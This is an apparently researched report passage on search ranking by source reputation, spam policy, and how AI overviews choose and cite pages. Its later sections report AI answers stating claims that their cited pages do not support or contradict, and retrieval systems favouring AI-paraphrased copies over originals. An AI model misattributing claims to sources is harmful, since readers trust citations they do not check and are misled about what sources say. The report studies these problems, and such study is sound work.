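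A second paper, *The Synthetic Gap* by Mathur, Zhao and colleagues, describes SAFE, a team of AI agents that investigates such groups, and gives an example of what it might find: every channel in a group uploading within the same five seconds. This is useful evidence, even though each video may look innocent, because it would rarely happen by chance. If channels uploaded once a day at random moments, a second channel would upload in the same five seconds as the first about once in 17,000 days, and two others would both do so about once in 300 million days. But people also schedule uploads for exactly noon, so timing alone would wrongly accuse some of them.

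The first paper tested the language model on stories read out by a synthetic voice, the category closest to written text. There, 95% of the channels or videos it marked as violations were violations, and it caught 83% of all violations. It did worse at clearing shocking or gory material aimed at children, where only 72% of what it approved was acceptable. The paper also reports that fewer than 1% of decisions were overturned, but that is a different measure from the 5% of marked items that were not violations, since many people whose channels disappear may never complain.

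The abstract on Google's research site, which credits Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026), goes further than the paper. It describes the system as deployed and reports that it removed 50,000 groups containing 130,000 channels over six months. That averages fewer than three channels per group, so most of the networks were small or the system found only parts of them. The SAFE paper lists the measures its team will use but gives no results.

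The argument for using group evidence applies to web pages better than the system does. A shared advertising account linked a pancake recipe to the network of 18 sites that He and Govindan found, a connection no reader could have guessed from the recipe alone. A video platform has a record of which device uploaded a file and when, but a search engine that crawls other people's sites does not, so it has to look for shared advertising codes, templates, hosting companies and links. Google says that its spam systems for search look for patterns and connections between sites that seem legitimate at first glance. Group evidence would still miss an owner with one enormous site, or a respected newspaper that has stopped checking its pages.

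### What Google documents and what marketers infer

Google keeps the details of its ranking signals secret because spammers would exploit them, as they did with PageRank. A large industry earns money by guessing what they are. The guesses are often sensible, but the trade press tends to report them next to Google's own statements, so readers can easily confuse the two.

Search Engine Journal's *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected* acknowledges that the research it covers is about video, but suggests that Google could use similar methods on web text, which is possible. Montti (2026) goes further in *Google Has Deployed A New AI Spam Detector Called SAFE*, giving reasons why SAFE may be part of Google's spam update for search. This connection is speculation, because the SAFE paper mentions only channels and video.

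Spam updates are hard to interpret. *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026) covers reports in August 2026 that an update had hit mass-generated pages. Site owners can see that they have lost visitors, but not whether the cause was the generated text, the newness of the site or its lack of links. According to a marketer's summary of a Google event, reported in *Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026), Google said it runs more spam updates because there is so much more new content, and that it uses AI to catch more spam.

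| Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Generated text is not against the rules in itself | Google's published guidance |
| Links and site-wide signals affect ranking | Google's published guidance, which gives no weights |
| Raters' marks do not directly move a page | Google's published guidance |
| PageRank now measures distance from known good sources | Lawyers' notes of an interview with a Google engineer |
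| Discover uses signals against AI slop | Google's slides, as the trade press reported them |
| The August 2026 spam update targeted mass-generated pages | Inference from sites that lost visitors |
| SAFE works on web search | Inference from a paper about video |

Surveys of marketers measure opinion. *Google's top ranking factors, according to 131 SEO professionals* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that they put matching the searcher's intent first, still regard links as influential, and think that original research does better than mass-produced AI content. These views may agree with Google's advice because they are right, or because the marketers have read that advice.

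For years, Google's representatives denied that it used any overall measure of a website's authority. But about 2,500 pages of internal documentation that leaked in May 2024 listed a field named "siteAuthority", as well as fields for recording a page's author. Google confirmed that the documents were genuine but warned against drawing conclusions from information that was out of context, outdated or incomplete. The documentation listed what Google could store, but not how much weight, if any, each item had in ranking.

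## What does ranking by source cost, and what are the alternatives?

Ranking by source makes the hospital's page easier to find and a careful newcomer's page harder to find, however good it is. Search engines have three main alternatives. They can judge each page on its content, whoever published it. They can let readers pick the sources they want to see more of. Or they can treat all sites alike except those that seem to mass-produce pages, which they rank lower. In practice, search engines mix these policies, each of which has supporters and drawbacks.

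### Judging the page whatever its origin

Google has held since 2023 that it should reward good pages regardless of how people make them. The best argument for this is that a correct page helps a reader just as much if a language model drafted it. Suppose a pharmacist knows painkillers well but writes awkward English. She gives a model her notes, gets back a clear page and checks every dose. A search engine that penalised machine-generated text would hide her page and might show a worse one that somebody wrote by hand. Judging pages on their content also means her lack of a reputation doesn't count against her.

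Readers might do some of the judging themselves. Liz Reed, Google's head of search, has said that people who click on links in AI answers choose "content that is richer and deeper", and that superficial generated pages attract few clicks, according to PPC Land (2026). But clicks measure interest rather than accuracy, and a patient may click on a detailed page that gives wrong information about kidneys.

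Good writing is no longer a reliable sign that a page has been checked. In the earlier example of 1,000 medical pages, publishers had checked only 20% of the well-written pages, but about 70% of the well-written pages that also carried a known publisher's mark.

By the same numbers, a search engine that required the mark would hide half of the careful work, because 90 of the 180 well-written pages that somebody had checked have no mark. There are another 684 unmarked ones that nobody checked, so it would be reasonable to distrust an unmarked page, though this would be a mistake about one time in nine.

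Checking facts instead of prose, as Google researchers tried in 2015, would not help much with the kind of advice the patient needs.

### Favouring established sources

News publishers are among the most vocal supporters of ranking by source. The publishers' association News Media Europe argues in *Defending news readers from the overreach of Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) that if Google really wanted trustworthy results, it would promote professional news publishers. Publishers would gain from this, but they do have reputations to lose, and a search engine can assess a publisher once instead of assessing every article.

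Some evidence suggests that the largest search engines already keep disreputable sites off their first pages, at least on contested subjects. *The Role of Search Engines* (2025), an audit of searches about LGBTIQ+ topics and people in three countries, counted first-page results from sites that score below 60 on NewsGuard's scale. Bing showed an average of 0.1 such results and Google 0.3, compared with 1.9 on the Russian search engine Yandex and 2.9 on Mojeek, a small British one. All four draw on much the same web, so the gap probably comes from how they index and rank it. The audit cannot show whether Bing and Google achieved their lower counts by scoring sites or by judging pages.

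Bing did much worse in the how-to searches that He and Govindan ran, where more than four in ten led to at least one site full of machine-generated text. The two results are compatible because NewsGuard rates news sites, while nobody rates most how-to sites. Ranking by source works best on subjects where somebody has already assessed the sources.

A search engine also needs a way to measure how established a site is, and age is a poor measure. In *CRED-1* (2026), a dataset of 2,672 domains from two public lists of unreliable sites, the median age was 14 years among those with a known registration date. About a quarter appeared in a ranking of the million most visited sites. Such lists probably miss many throwaway domains, which disappear before anyone notices them, so the typical unreliable site may be younger. Even so, a rule that favoured old domains would help many of these sites and hold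 back the pharmacist.

### Independent sites that lost their readers

In September 2023 Google rolled out a new version of its helpful content update, which it had announced a year earlier to assess how helpful a site's content was. Many independent publishers lost most of their visitors, some as many as 95%, according to PPC Land. The British gaming site GGRecon had its best month in August 2023 and closed in October 2024. The Spanish car site Test Coches went from 3 million monthly readers to thousands. Ready Steady Cut, which covers film and television, lost half its traffic overnight, laid off about 20 writers and spent $20,360 trying to recover. A year later it had seen no meaningful improvement.

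Google invited 20 of the affected publishers to an event in October 2024. Danny Sullivan, who spoke for Google's search team, reportedly said that many of the sites had "nothing wrong" with their content. HouseFresh, which reviews air purifiers, regained its traffic only in October 2025, after two years of work on the site.

Tom Capper of Moz, a company that sells search marketing software, compared the sites that lost from these updates with other sites. The losing sites averaged 37 on Moz's Brand Authority score, which depends heavily on how many people search for a site by name, while other sites averaged between 50 and 52, PPC Land reports. Losing sites also had a link-based score about twice as high as their brand score, compared with 1.4 times for other sites. The pattern did not appear in periods without such an update.

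PPC Land concludes that Google was measuring the power of brands instead of the quality of content. Capper's figures fit that explanation, but they also fit Google's stated aim of demoting sites built to catch search traffic. A site with many links that few people look for by name could be one of those or a good independent site, and the two look alike from outside. The complaints don't settle the matter either, because owners of sites that deserved to fall have little reason to admit it to a reporter.

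Mistakes of this kind harm more than the sites involved. The earlier condition said that care pays if p × V > G, where p is the chance of exposure, V the value of a good name and G the gain from cutting corners. If a ranking system also demotes careful publishers by mistake, with probability q, care protects a publisher only from the extra risk, and the condition becomes

(p − q) × V > G.

Suppose a site is worth 100,000 euros and its owner could save 15,000 by skipping the checks. If Google demotes 30% of careless sites and 5% of careful ones, checking is worth 25,000 euros to her, so she keeps doing it. If Google still demotes 30% of careless sites but also 20% of careful ones, checking is worth only 10,000 euros, and she is better off skipping it. Wrongly demoting more careful sites therefore removes her financial reason to check, even though Google catches as many careless sites as before.

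Small publishers lost 60% of their search traffic in two years, according to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat cited by PPC Land. Some of that loss is due to AI answers, because people who read them click on fewer links, so the figure does not show how much traffic moved to larger publishers.

### Who may use a newspaper's reputation?

If a search engine ranks established sites higher, those sites can charge other companies to host pages that the companies want to rank well. Google calls this site reputation abuse, and marketers call it parasite SEO (search engine optimisation). Google banned it in March 2024 and began issuing penalties by hand, known as manual actions, that May.

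The content strategist Lars Lofgren estimated in September 2024 that Forbes Marketplace made $300 million to $400 million a year by publishing product recommendations under the magazine's name. PPC Land reports that a week later the Forbes Advisor pages dropped in the rankings for 1.7 million queries. When Google extended its enforcement against site reputation abuse to Germany in January 2025, coupon pages on news sites vanished from the top results for Zalando discount codes, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025).

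Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) warned publishers that moving the pages to another folder or subdomain of the same site would not help and might count as an attempt to evade the policy. From then on, pages whose main aim was to exploit the site's ranking could break the policy even if the publisher's own staff had overseen them.

After publishers complained, the European Commission opened formal proceedings on 13 November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restricts what the largest online platforms can do to the businesses that depend on them, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reported that Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, feared news publishers were losing "important revenues at a difficult time for the industry", and that the Commission hoped to finish within 12 months.

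Google replied the same day in *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam*. Its example is a dubious payday lender that pays a respected site to host its pages. Readers mistake the lender's pages for the respected site's own, and ranking software treats them that way too. Google added that smaller creators supported the policy because rented pages pushed their own work down in the results, and that a German court had found the policy valid, reasonable and consistently applied.

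News Media Europe answered the next day with a post that parodies Google's almost sentence by sentence. In its example, a struggling local newspaper tries to "monetise its reputation" by hosting a brand's pages to pay for its reporting. Both sides therefore agree that the newspaper is selling its reputation, but they disagree about whether it may do so.

Lofgren, a frequent critic of Google, sided with the company. He thought a regulator should instead look at what had happened to independent sites in 2023. His objection has some merit, since the larger publishers could lobby for an investigation and the small ones got none.

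The publishers have a stronger argument about editorial oversight. If a newspaper checks a partner's loan guide as carefully as its own articles and will answer for any errors, it has earned the trust that readers give the page. Since November 2024, Google has judged such pages by why they are on the site, which an outsider has to guess, rather than by whether the newspaper checked them. But the coupon pages in the German results and the reviews at Sports Illustrated don't seem to have had careful oversight, and Google was probably right about most of the pages its rule caught.

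The Commission's case came close to a fine before Google gave way. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Adjust Its Site Reputation Abuse Policy For EU News Sites* (2026) reported that Google offered changes for news sites in May 2026. In July the European Commission (2026) fined Google €890 million in two other cases under the same Act. Google then announced in its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) that from 30 August its manual actions under this rule would no longer affect what people see in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Instead, it may treat the affected section as a separate site, which over time has to rank on its own. Eligible publishers can take disputes to mediation after asking Google to reconsider. The policy has not changed outside the European Economic Area.

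Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, distinguishes two remedies. A penalty pushes a page below the place it would otherwise hold, while separation only removes the boost from its host site. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coupon page scores 30 on its own and gains 40 from the standing of the newspaper that hosts it. Its total of 70 beats an independent coupon site that scores 45. After separation it scores 30, so it loses to that site but still beats one that scores 20. After a penalty it might not appear at all. Because Google has dropped the penalties in the EEA, the same page can now rank in Germany but be missing from results in the United States.

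Separating a page's ranking from its host's seems the fairer remedy, because the page keeps whatever standing it has earned and the host keeps its own. It also protects newcomers, who then compete against the page alone and not the newspaper that hosts it. However, readers who open the page still see the newspaper's name at the top, and Google has not said how long separation takes.

A Commission spokesman welcomed "the repeal of this policy" and said the Commission would monitor how Google applied the new version, according to The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). He did not say that the proceeding was closed. Google describes the change as an adjustment to enforcement and still objects that a broad reading of the Act could stop it from protecting its results. It also said that European searchers will miss out on its spam protection, according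 to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe* (2026).

### Letting readers choose

A search engine could avoid much of this argument by letting readers decide which sources they trust. Google offers a limited version called Preferred Sources, which began as an experiment in June 2025. Users add websites in their search settings and then see more of them in Top Stories, the block of news articles in search results. Since 27 May 2026, links to those sites in AI Overviews and AI Mode have also carried a "Preferred" label.

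Any site that publishes fresh content is eligible, but readers can choose only a whole domain or subdomain, so they can't prefer just a newspaper's health section unless it has its own subdomain. Publishers can give readers a link or button that opens the settings page with their site already filled in.

Google reports in *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* that people have chosen more than 345,000 different sources and are "twice as likely" to click through to a preferred one. The first number counts sites and would include a site chosen only by its owner, so it shows that choices are varied but not how many readers make them.

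The second number does not show that the label makes people click, because readers choose sites that they already like to visit. Suppose someone clicks on one in five of the links she sees to her favourite newspaper and one in ten of the links to other sites. If she adds the newspaper to her Preferred Sources and her habits stay the same, she will be twice as likely to click on a preferred source as on any other, even though the label has had no effect.

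To measure the label's effect, Google would have to hide it at random from some people who had chosen a site, then compare their clicks on that site with those of people who could still see the label. Google could easily do this, but its announcement does not describe such a test.

The strongest argument for the feature is that it leaves the judgement to readers, who may know from years of experience that a local paper is careful. It is also hard to abuse, because an owner who created a thousand accounts and preferred his own site on all of them would change the results only for those accounts. But publishers who ask their readers for support compete on loyalty, and loyal readers may not be well informed. A herbal remedy seller's customers can add his site as easily as patients can add the hospital's.

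The feature that lets readers choose preferred sites does little for new sites, because readers cannot choose a site they have never found. It also does little for someone with a single question about ibuprofen, who has probably never thought about which medical publisher she prefers.

Google announced another label at the same time, "Highly Cited", for articles that many other stories have cited. Google also marks articles that explicitly refer to a highly cited one. The label applies to an article rather than a site, so a small newspaper that breaks a story about a school board could earn it ahead of the national papers that repeat the story. The label helps readers find the original report, which is usually the one whose author spoke to the people involved.

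The label shows influence rather than accuracy. A false report that twenty outlets repeated would qualify, and a network of generated sites could earn the label by citing one another. Google would have to discount citations from such sites, which requires judging which sources to trust.

### Demoting mass-produced pages

A search engine can target the worst sites instead of choosing which ones to favour. Google's rule against scaled content abuse does this, and Kagi, a small subscription search engine, has gone further. Its users can report a result as AI-generated, and Kagi then checks the report using its own signals (*Introducing SlopStop*, 2025).

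Kagi ranks a domain lower and marks it as slop if it mainly publishes AI-generated content. If most of a site's content is not AI-generated, Kagi labels any AI-generated pages but does not change their ranking. It always ranks generated images and videos lower, and users can filter them out. Kagi's Small Web programme gives more prominence to sites by people it has verified as human creators.

Judging whole sites is much safer than judging single pages if the detector's errors are independent. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of human-written pages, and a search engine checks 15 pages from each site and demotes the site if at least eight are flagged. With independent errors, a site written entirely by people would have about a one in seven billion chance of demotion. But errors often come from a writer's style, which makes them correlated across that writer's pages. If the detector misjudges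 half of what one writer produces, that writer's site has an even chance of demotion.

Kagi defines slop as deceptive or low-value AI content made to manipulate rankings or attract attention, but it ranks a domain lower for publishing mostly AI-generated content of any kind. That rule would cover the pharmacist who has a model write up her notes and checks every dose, even though her work doesn't fit the definition. The 26,000 unread recipes fit both the definition and the rule, but their owner could try to avoid the lower ranking by running them through a humaniser or moving them to a new domain.

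Users can notice and report things that software misses, such as an author who doesn't exist. Competitors and angry readers can also report pages out of spite, so Kagi checks the reports. In November 2025 it promised to share its database of slop domains, and outsiders would need something like that to count its mistakes. The launch post gives no error rates and no figures on whether results improved. Kagi's users are also unusual in caring enough about search to pay for it, and the scheme might attract far more false reports on a service with billions of users.

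### Simulated changes to the ranking

Outside researchers cannot change a search engine's rankings, so they simulate changes. Carragher, Williams and Carley (2024), in *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions*, looked for a way to cut traffic to unreliable news sites without penalising any site for its reputation. They targeted link schemes, sites that publish huge numbers of links to lift other sites in the rankings, because unreliable news sites get a disproportionate share of these links.

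Their first test used 3,211 news sites, about two thirds of them rated reliable. They took a fifth of the known unreliable sites, found the domains that linked to them in bulk, and deleted those domains' links. A statistical model then predicted how many visitors each news site would still get. Predicted traffic fell 35% for unreliable sites and 11% for reliable ones. When the team also gave less weight to links that a site repeats across many pages, for example in a sidebar, the drops were 32% and 5%. As a control, they halved every site's incoming links. This reduced predicted traffic by 28% for both groups, so the benefit came from choosing the right links to ignore.

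For the second test, Carragher and colleagues computed PageRank for 93.9 million domains with 1.6 billion links between them. They extended their list of link schemes with the reverse of TrustRank, which starts from known bad sites and follows links backwards to the sites that point to them. They also tried simpler methods that reward or punish the news sites directly.

| Change to PageRank | Unreliable news sites | Reliable news sites |
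|---|---|---|
| All random jumps go to reliable news sites | Rises to 4.7 times its old value | Rises to 646 times its old value |
| No random jumps go to unreliable news sites | Falls 38% | No change |
| Ignore links from the extended list of link schemes | Falls 10% | Falls 2% |
| Ignore only schemes that serve both casinos and news sites | Falls 5% | Falls 1% |

The method in the first row is close to TrustRank and has a side effect that isn't obvious from the theory. News sites link to one another, so some trust would pass from reliable ones to unreliable ones. Unreliable news sites would still rank far below reliable ones, but they would gain on all other sites. A nurse's site with no links, for example, would fall further behind an unreliable news site.

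Punishing unreliable sites directly works much better in these figures, but someone has to compile a list of them. Carragher and colleagues used ratings mainly from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, and the unreliable sites with a political label were overwhelmingly on the extreme right. A search company that adopted such a list would face accusations of political bias, however carefully it had chosen. The team preferred to target links because site owners control what they publish but not who links to them.

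Even the indirect method harmed sites it wasn't aimed at. Some 2.8 million domains lost more than a tenth of their PageRank. Among the sites that lost at least half, 172 were law and government sites, 89 were universities or colleges, and only 14 were gambling sites. Link schemes apparently link to respectable institutions to disguise themselves. Wikipedia had one of the ten highest scores for association with link schemes. Restricting the list to schemes that served both casinos and unreliable news spared about a million domains, but halved the effect on unreliable sites.

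These simulations cover one ranking signal, which modern search engines combine with many others, so a 10% fall in PageRank may not change a page's position. They also deal with news sites that somebody has rated, whereas most generated recipe or health sites have no rating.

A simulation of social media feeds suggests that reordering by credibility can at least be efficient. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) combined human ratings with automated checks of each post, then balanced credibility against the platform's original score. At one setting of that balance, simple reordering came within 4% of the best possible result on both measures for people who looked at only a few posts. The gap was wider for people who scrolled further. Search might be an easier case because most searchers look at only the first few results, but the method depends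 on knowing which posts are credible, which is the problem with the ibuprofen page.

### Comparing the policies

All four policies give the search company some power, but they differ in how easily outsiders can check whether it uses that power fairly. In *Case DMA.100193* (2026), one of the two decisions behind the July fines, the European Commission found that Google ranked its own services more favourably, including those for comparing prices and booking flights. A rule about which publishers count as trustworthy is harder to audit than a company's treatment of its own services, because an outsider cannot easily tell an unfair demotion from a deserved one. Mistakes by a larger search company also do more harm. A publisher may have to close if Google misjudges it, but would lose only a few visitors if Kagi did.

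| Policy | Harm to honest newcomers | Ease of gaming | Power given to the search company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the page whatever its origin | Small in principle, but careful pages compete with many fluent unchecked ones | Easy, because a language model can supply good writing | Moderate: it decides what counts as quality |
| Favour established or verified sources | Large, because they have no record and few links | Hard to do from nothing, easier for those who can buy or rent a known name | Large: it decides whose reputation counts |
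| Let each reader choose sources | Moderate, because readers choose names they already know | Hard, since a choice affects only the person who makes it | Small, apart from deciding how much each choice counts |
| Demote mass-produced sites | Small if the judgement is right, severe and slow to undo if it is wrong | Moderate: owners can disguise the text or change domains | Large: outsiders can rarely check its verdicts |

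## What becomes of source-based trust when an AI system answers directly?

All four ranking policies leave the reader with a list of pages to choose from. A patient who asks Google about ibuprofen and ramipril may now get a paragraph above that list, with a few small links, and never open the hospital's page, the newspaper column or the anonymous article. Software has then chosen her sources. A publisher's reputation can still help her only if the software chose good publishers and reported them faithfully. Someone must also bear a loss when it fails to do so.

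### From the question to the answer

In November 2026 Google published a guide for website owners, *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*. Schwartz (2026) quotes its explanation of how pages get into AI answers in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. According to the guide, Google's systems start with the ordinary ranked results for the patient's query, check that they are relevant, and pass snippets (short extracts) to the language model. If the model runs related searches, these add more pages.

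The model drafts the paragraph from this material. It might take a warning about kidneys from the hospital and a reassuring sentence from the anonymous site. The system then links to pages that support the information, which Google calls corroboration. On this description, a linked page agrees with a sentence but may not be its source. As with Goldman's two experts, agreement adds evidence only if somebody reached the conclusion independently, yet a site that copied the claim counts as corroboration just as much as one whose pharmacist looked it up.

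Google's systems choose which links to display by balancing quality signals from ranking against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources. An answer could therefore use a warning from a hospital's page but link to another page instead, because that page adds variety.

| Step | What determines the sources | What the patient sees |
|---|---|---|
| Results for her question | Google's ranking systems | The ordinary results, further down the page |
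| Related searches | The model writes the queries, and ranking supplies the pages | Only their effect on the answer |
| Drafting | The model uses some extracts and leaves out others | A finished paragraph |
| Attaching links | Software that matches pages to sentences | Link icons in or beside the text |
| Display | Quality signals, layout and variety | A few site names and titles |

In ordinary results, the patient sees a site's name next to each extract and can read the extract with that name in mind. In an AI answer, she usually reads the claim before its source. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* that an overview shows three sources automatically and hides the rest behind a button or link icon.

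Google has spent much of 2026 changing how these links look. *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced one set of changes in May, and *Google AI Mode and AI Overview updates work to elevate links* (Li, 2026) reported another in October. But the links have also moved further down, and a more noticeable link does little for readers who stop before reaching it. The first inline link used to appear in the first third of an Overview more than 75% of the time, but by November that had dropped to about 50%, according to *Google Pushing Links In AI Overviews Further Down The AI-Generated Answer* (Schwartz, 2026).

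### Which pages do the answers cite?

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions were about health, politics and the environment, and people had typed all of them into AI systems before, such as whether two named medicines could be taken together. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers extracted the text of 19,154 of these pages, and the detector Pangram marked about 16% of them as AI-generated.

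Copilot had the highest share of cited pages flagged as AI-written, at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%. These figures are probably somewhat low because the totals include pages the researchers could not read. Pangram also missed 31% of articles from a handful of sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. None of the 200 flagged pages the researchers checked disclosed any use of AI.

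The overall 16% is close to the figure of about one in seven pages for ordinary search results, and neither figure shows how many pages went unchecked. Some of the flagged pages came from a US government archive of medical papers, where authors may have used a model to polish work that other scientists then reviewed.

The distribution of citations across sites matters more for source-based trust than the average. The 25 most cited sites, which include Wikipedia, government bodies and scientific publishers, received 23.8% of all citations. Of the sites in the data, 59.1% appeared only once and another 16.5% only twice. About 97% of the AI-generated pages were outside the top 25. A reader can learn over the years whether to trust Wikipedia, but she can't do that with a site she sees once.

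In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues sent 11,500 queries to Google Search and to the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared Google's AI overviews with ordinary results for the same queries. Overviews appeared for 51.5% of the 5,000 queries that best represented real searches, and for 65.6% of the whole set, which contained many full questions.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found a much lower rate, with overviews appearing on 13.7% of 55,393 trending searches run over 40 days in March and April 2026. More than half of those searches were about sports, where people often type only a team's name. Overviews appeared on 64.7% of searches that began with a question word such as "how" or "can", so someone who types out her question about ibuprofen will probably get one.

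Overviews and ordinary results draw on largely different pages. Grossman and colleagues measured the overlap as the number of pages on both lists divided by the number on either, and it averaged 0.18. Two lists of nine pages that shared three would have an overlap of 0.2. The first ordinary result came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites for 52.7% of queries, compared with 40.0% for the first source in an overview and 32.6% for the first in a Gemini answer. Overviews and Gemini were also less likely than ordinary results to include government and educational sites, and more likely to include YouTube, which Google owns.

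AI answers seem to rely less on a site's fame than ordinary search ranking does. This could help a pharmacist with a careful new site, but also the owner of an anonymous site full of unread articles.

Less famous sources are not necessarily less reliable. Xu and colleagues scored sites from 0 to 1 using a published measure that combines several ratings of news sites' credibility. The sites that overviews cited averaged 0.732, against 0.611 for everything on the first page of results. Much of the difference comes from social media, which supplied half of the first-page links and 14% of the overviews' sources. The overviews' sources were about as credible as the first three links on the page, which people are most likely to click. On the same searches, those links averaged 0.753 and the overviews' sources 0.736.

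The scores cover only about 60% of the links cited in overviews and mostly leave out small or specialised sites. Xu and colleagues also mention an earlier study, based on ratings that sort sites into a few broad classes, which found that overviews cited less credible sources than ordinary search did. Grossman and colleagues found a small gap in the same direction on political queries. Sources of medium or low credibility made up 11.4% of the rated sources in overviews, compared with 10.6% in ordinary results and 15.0% in Gemini's answers.

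### Does the publisher's name affect the choice?

Links and site-wide signals influence which pages reach the model, but the model may treat those pages very differently from a human reader. Alexander Wan and colleagues tested this in 2024 by giving language models web pages that disagreed. The models mostly favoured the page that seemed most relevant to the question, and largely ignored things that people care about, such as scientific references or a neutral tone. If that still holds, the anonymous article could influence the answer more than the hospital's leaflet simply by repeating the words "ibuprofen with ramipril" more often.

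Retrieval software may also favour generated text over human writing with the same meaning, a tendency researchers call source bias. In the original experiments, first published in 2023, Sunhao Dai and colleagues used language models to rewrite human-written documents without changing their meaning, then searched a collection containing both versions. Newer search programs, which use neural networks to compare meanings, tended to rank the rewritten copy above the original. Older programs that match words showed no preference for the copies. A later explanation is that the neural programs overrate text with low perplexity, meaning predictable wording, which some AI detectors also look for.

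If source bias affects live search, a site owner could have a model paraphrase a hospital's leaflet and outrank the original. Grossman and colleagues cite several further experiments that found retrieval systems favouring generated text, but point out that all of them used small, closed collections of documents. A live search engine also uses links, page age and many other signals, which could hide or outweigh the bias.

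The evidence from live systems is weak. Graphite found that mainly AI-generated articles made up a slightly larger share of the articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited than of those that ranked in Google. This could reflect a modest bias toward generated text, but it could also happen if answer engines cite more small sites. Testing which explanation is right would require publishing matched pairs of generated and human-written pages on comparable sites and seeing which ones the engines cite.

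An operator can also tell a model which publishers to prefer. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*. They were preparing a University of Iceland service to answer questions about the European Union ahead of an August 2026 referendum on resuming membership talks. They put 287 questions to Google's Gemini 3 Pro with web search, once with a list of trusted websites in its instructions and once without. The list raised the share of citations to those websites from 12% to 21%. Most citations still went to other websites, though those could also be reliable.

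The same team found that apparently trivial settings can matter more than the trusted list. The version of the service it was preparing to launch did not cite RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, in any of its 287 web answers. In the test of the trusted list, RÚV got 50 citations with the list and 50 without it. That test used the same model and questions, but it collected citations in a different format and ran on different days. Nobody had decided to exclude RÚV, whereas a newspaper editor who dropped it as a source would have to defend the decision.

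### A vetted library or the open web

A firmer way to control the sources is to restrict the model to a chosen set. Einarsson and colleagues compared this with open web search by having the service answer each of the 287 questions twice, once from about 670 articles that experts wrote and editors approved between 2011 and 2013, and once from whatever the model found online. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers and flagged any source they considered unsuitable.

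| | Vetted articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews in which the answer addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Answers with at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |
| Answered questions publishable after minor edits | 87% | 72% |

The comparison in the second row is uneven. Editors had already approved the vetted articles, so reviewers could flag them only as outdated. They could flag web pages as untrustworthy or irrelevant, and 87 of their 110 flags on web pages were for untrustworthiness. Agreement between reviewers is also uncertain, because few answers had more than one reviewer. The figure for the open web is still worrying, since the model had instructions to avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites.

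When the vetted articles did not cover a question, the model usually reported this. The reviewers had to count such responses as failures to answer, but a patient asking about two medicines may be better off with no answer than with a confident one from an unknown site. For a pancake recipe, the open web is more useful. A health service could build its own vetted library, but somebody would have to keep it up to date, and the Icelandic articles were more than a decade old.

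Readers cannot solve the problem themselves, because the reviewers did not score web answers with a flagged source significantly worse than the rest on addressing the question, staying on topic or reading well. Source-based trust is supposed to help when the text itself offers no clue to its reliability, but an AI answer presents every source in the same even prose.

### Do the links support the claims?

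A link to a hospital helps only if the hospital's page contains what the answer attributes to it. Xu and colleagues used a language model to split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each one with the full text of the cited pages. Two people checked a sample of 100 of the model's judgements and agreed with 98.

The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims. Another 7.0% did not appear in any cited page, 2.7% contradicted one, and on the remaining 1.4% the cited pages disagreed with each other. The researchers could not read the social media posts and videos that some overviews cited. If those posts and videos supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Some claims about weather forecasts and school closures counted as errors only because the cited page had changed before the researchers saved it.

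Unsupported claims cluster in some overviews, and 41.9% of overviews contained none. If the errors were scattered at random, only about a quarter of overviews with the typical twelve claims would be free of them, given that 89% of claims were supported (0.89 to the twelfth power). Health had the highest share of supported claims of the 19 subjects, at 94.8%, which still leaves about two unsupported claims for every three overviews of typical length.

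The test measures whether AI overviews accurately report what their sources say, not whether the claims are true, since a source can be wrong and an unsupported claim can be right. The overviews' faithfulness to their sources was largely independent of how credible those sources were, so choosing better publishers would not by itself make the overviews match the pages they cite.

Readers can rely less on a publisher's name when an AI system answers directly. A hospital's pharmacist has read the leaflet that the hospital signs, but nobody at the hospital has seen the sentence that an AI overview places beside its link. The hospital is then in a position like that of Caroline Williams, whose name appeared on an article that she could neither check nor stop, although in the hospital's case no one intends to deceive.

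In a large experiment, Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral found that adding references to AI search answers made people trust the answers more, even when the references were wrong or invented. In a study from the Technion, an Israeli university, almost no users questioned the chatbot's choice of sources. A citation can therefore reassure people who do not check it, much like the "medically reviewed by" line on an anonymous site.

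Accuracy is harder to measure. An outside analysis in 2026 tested overviews on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI compiled. In The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), a Google spokesperson objected that the benchmark was full of errors, that one AI had graded another, and that the questions did not reflect what people search for. The objection about the questions is fair. The objection about the grader also applies to Xu and colleagues, so their check against human judgement matters. They used real searches, but only popular ones, which rarely include questions about drug interactions.

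### What a publisher earns when nobody clicks

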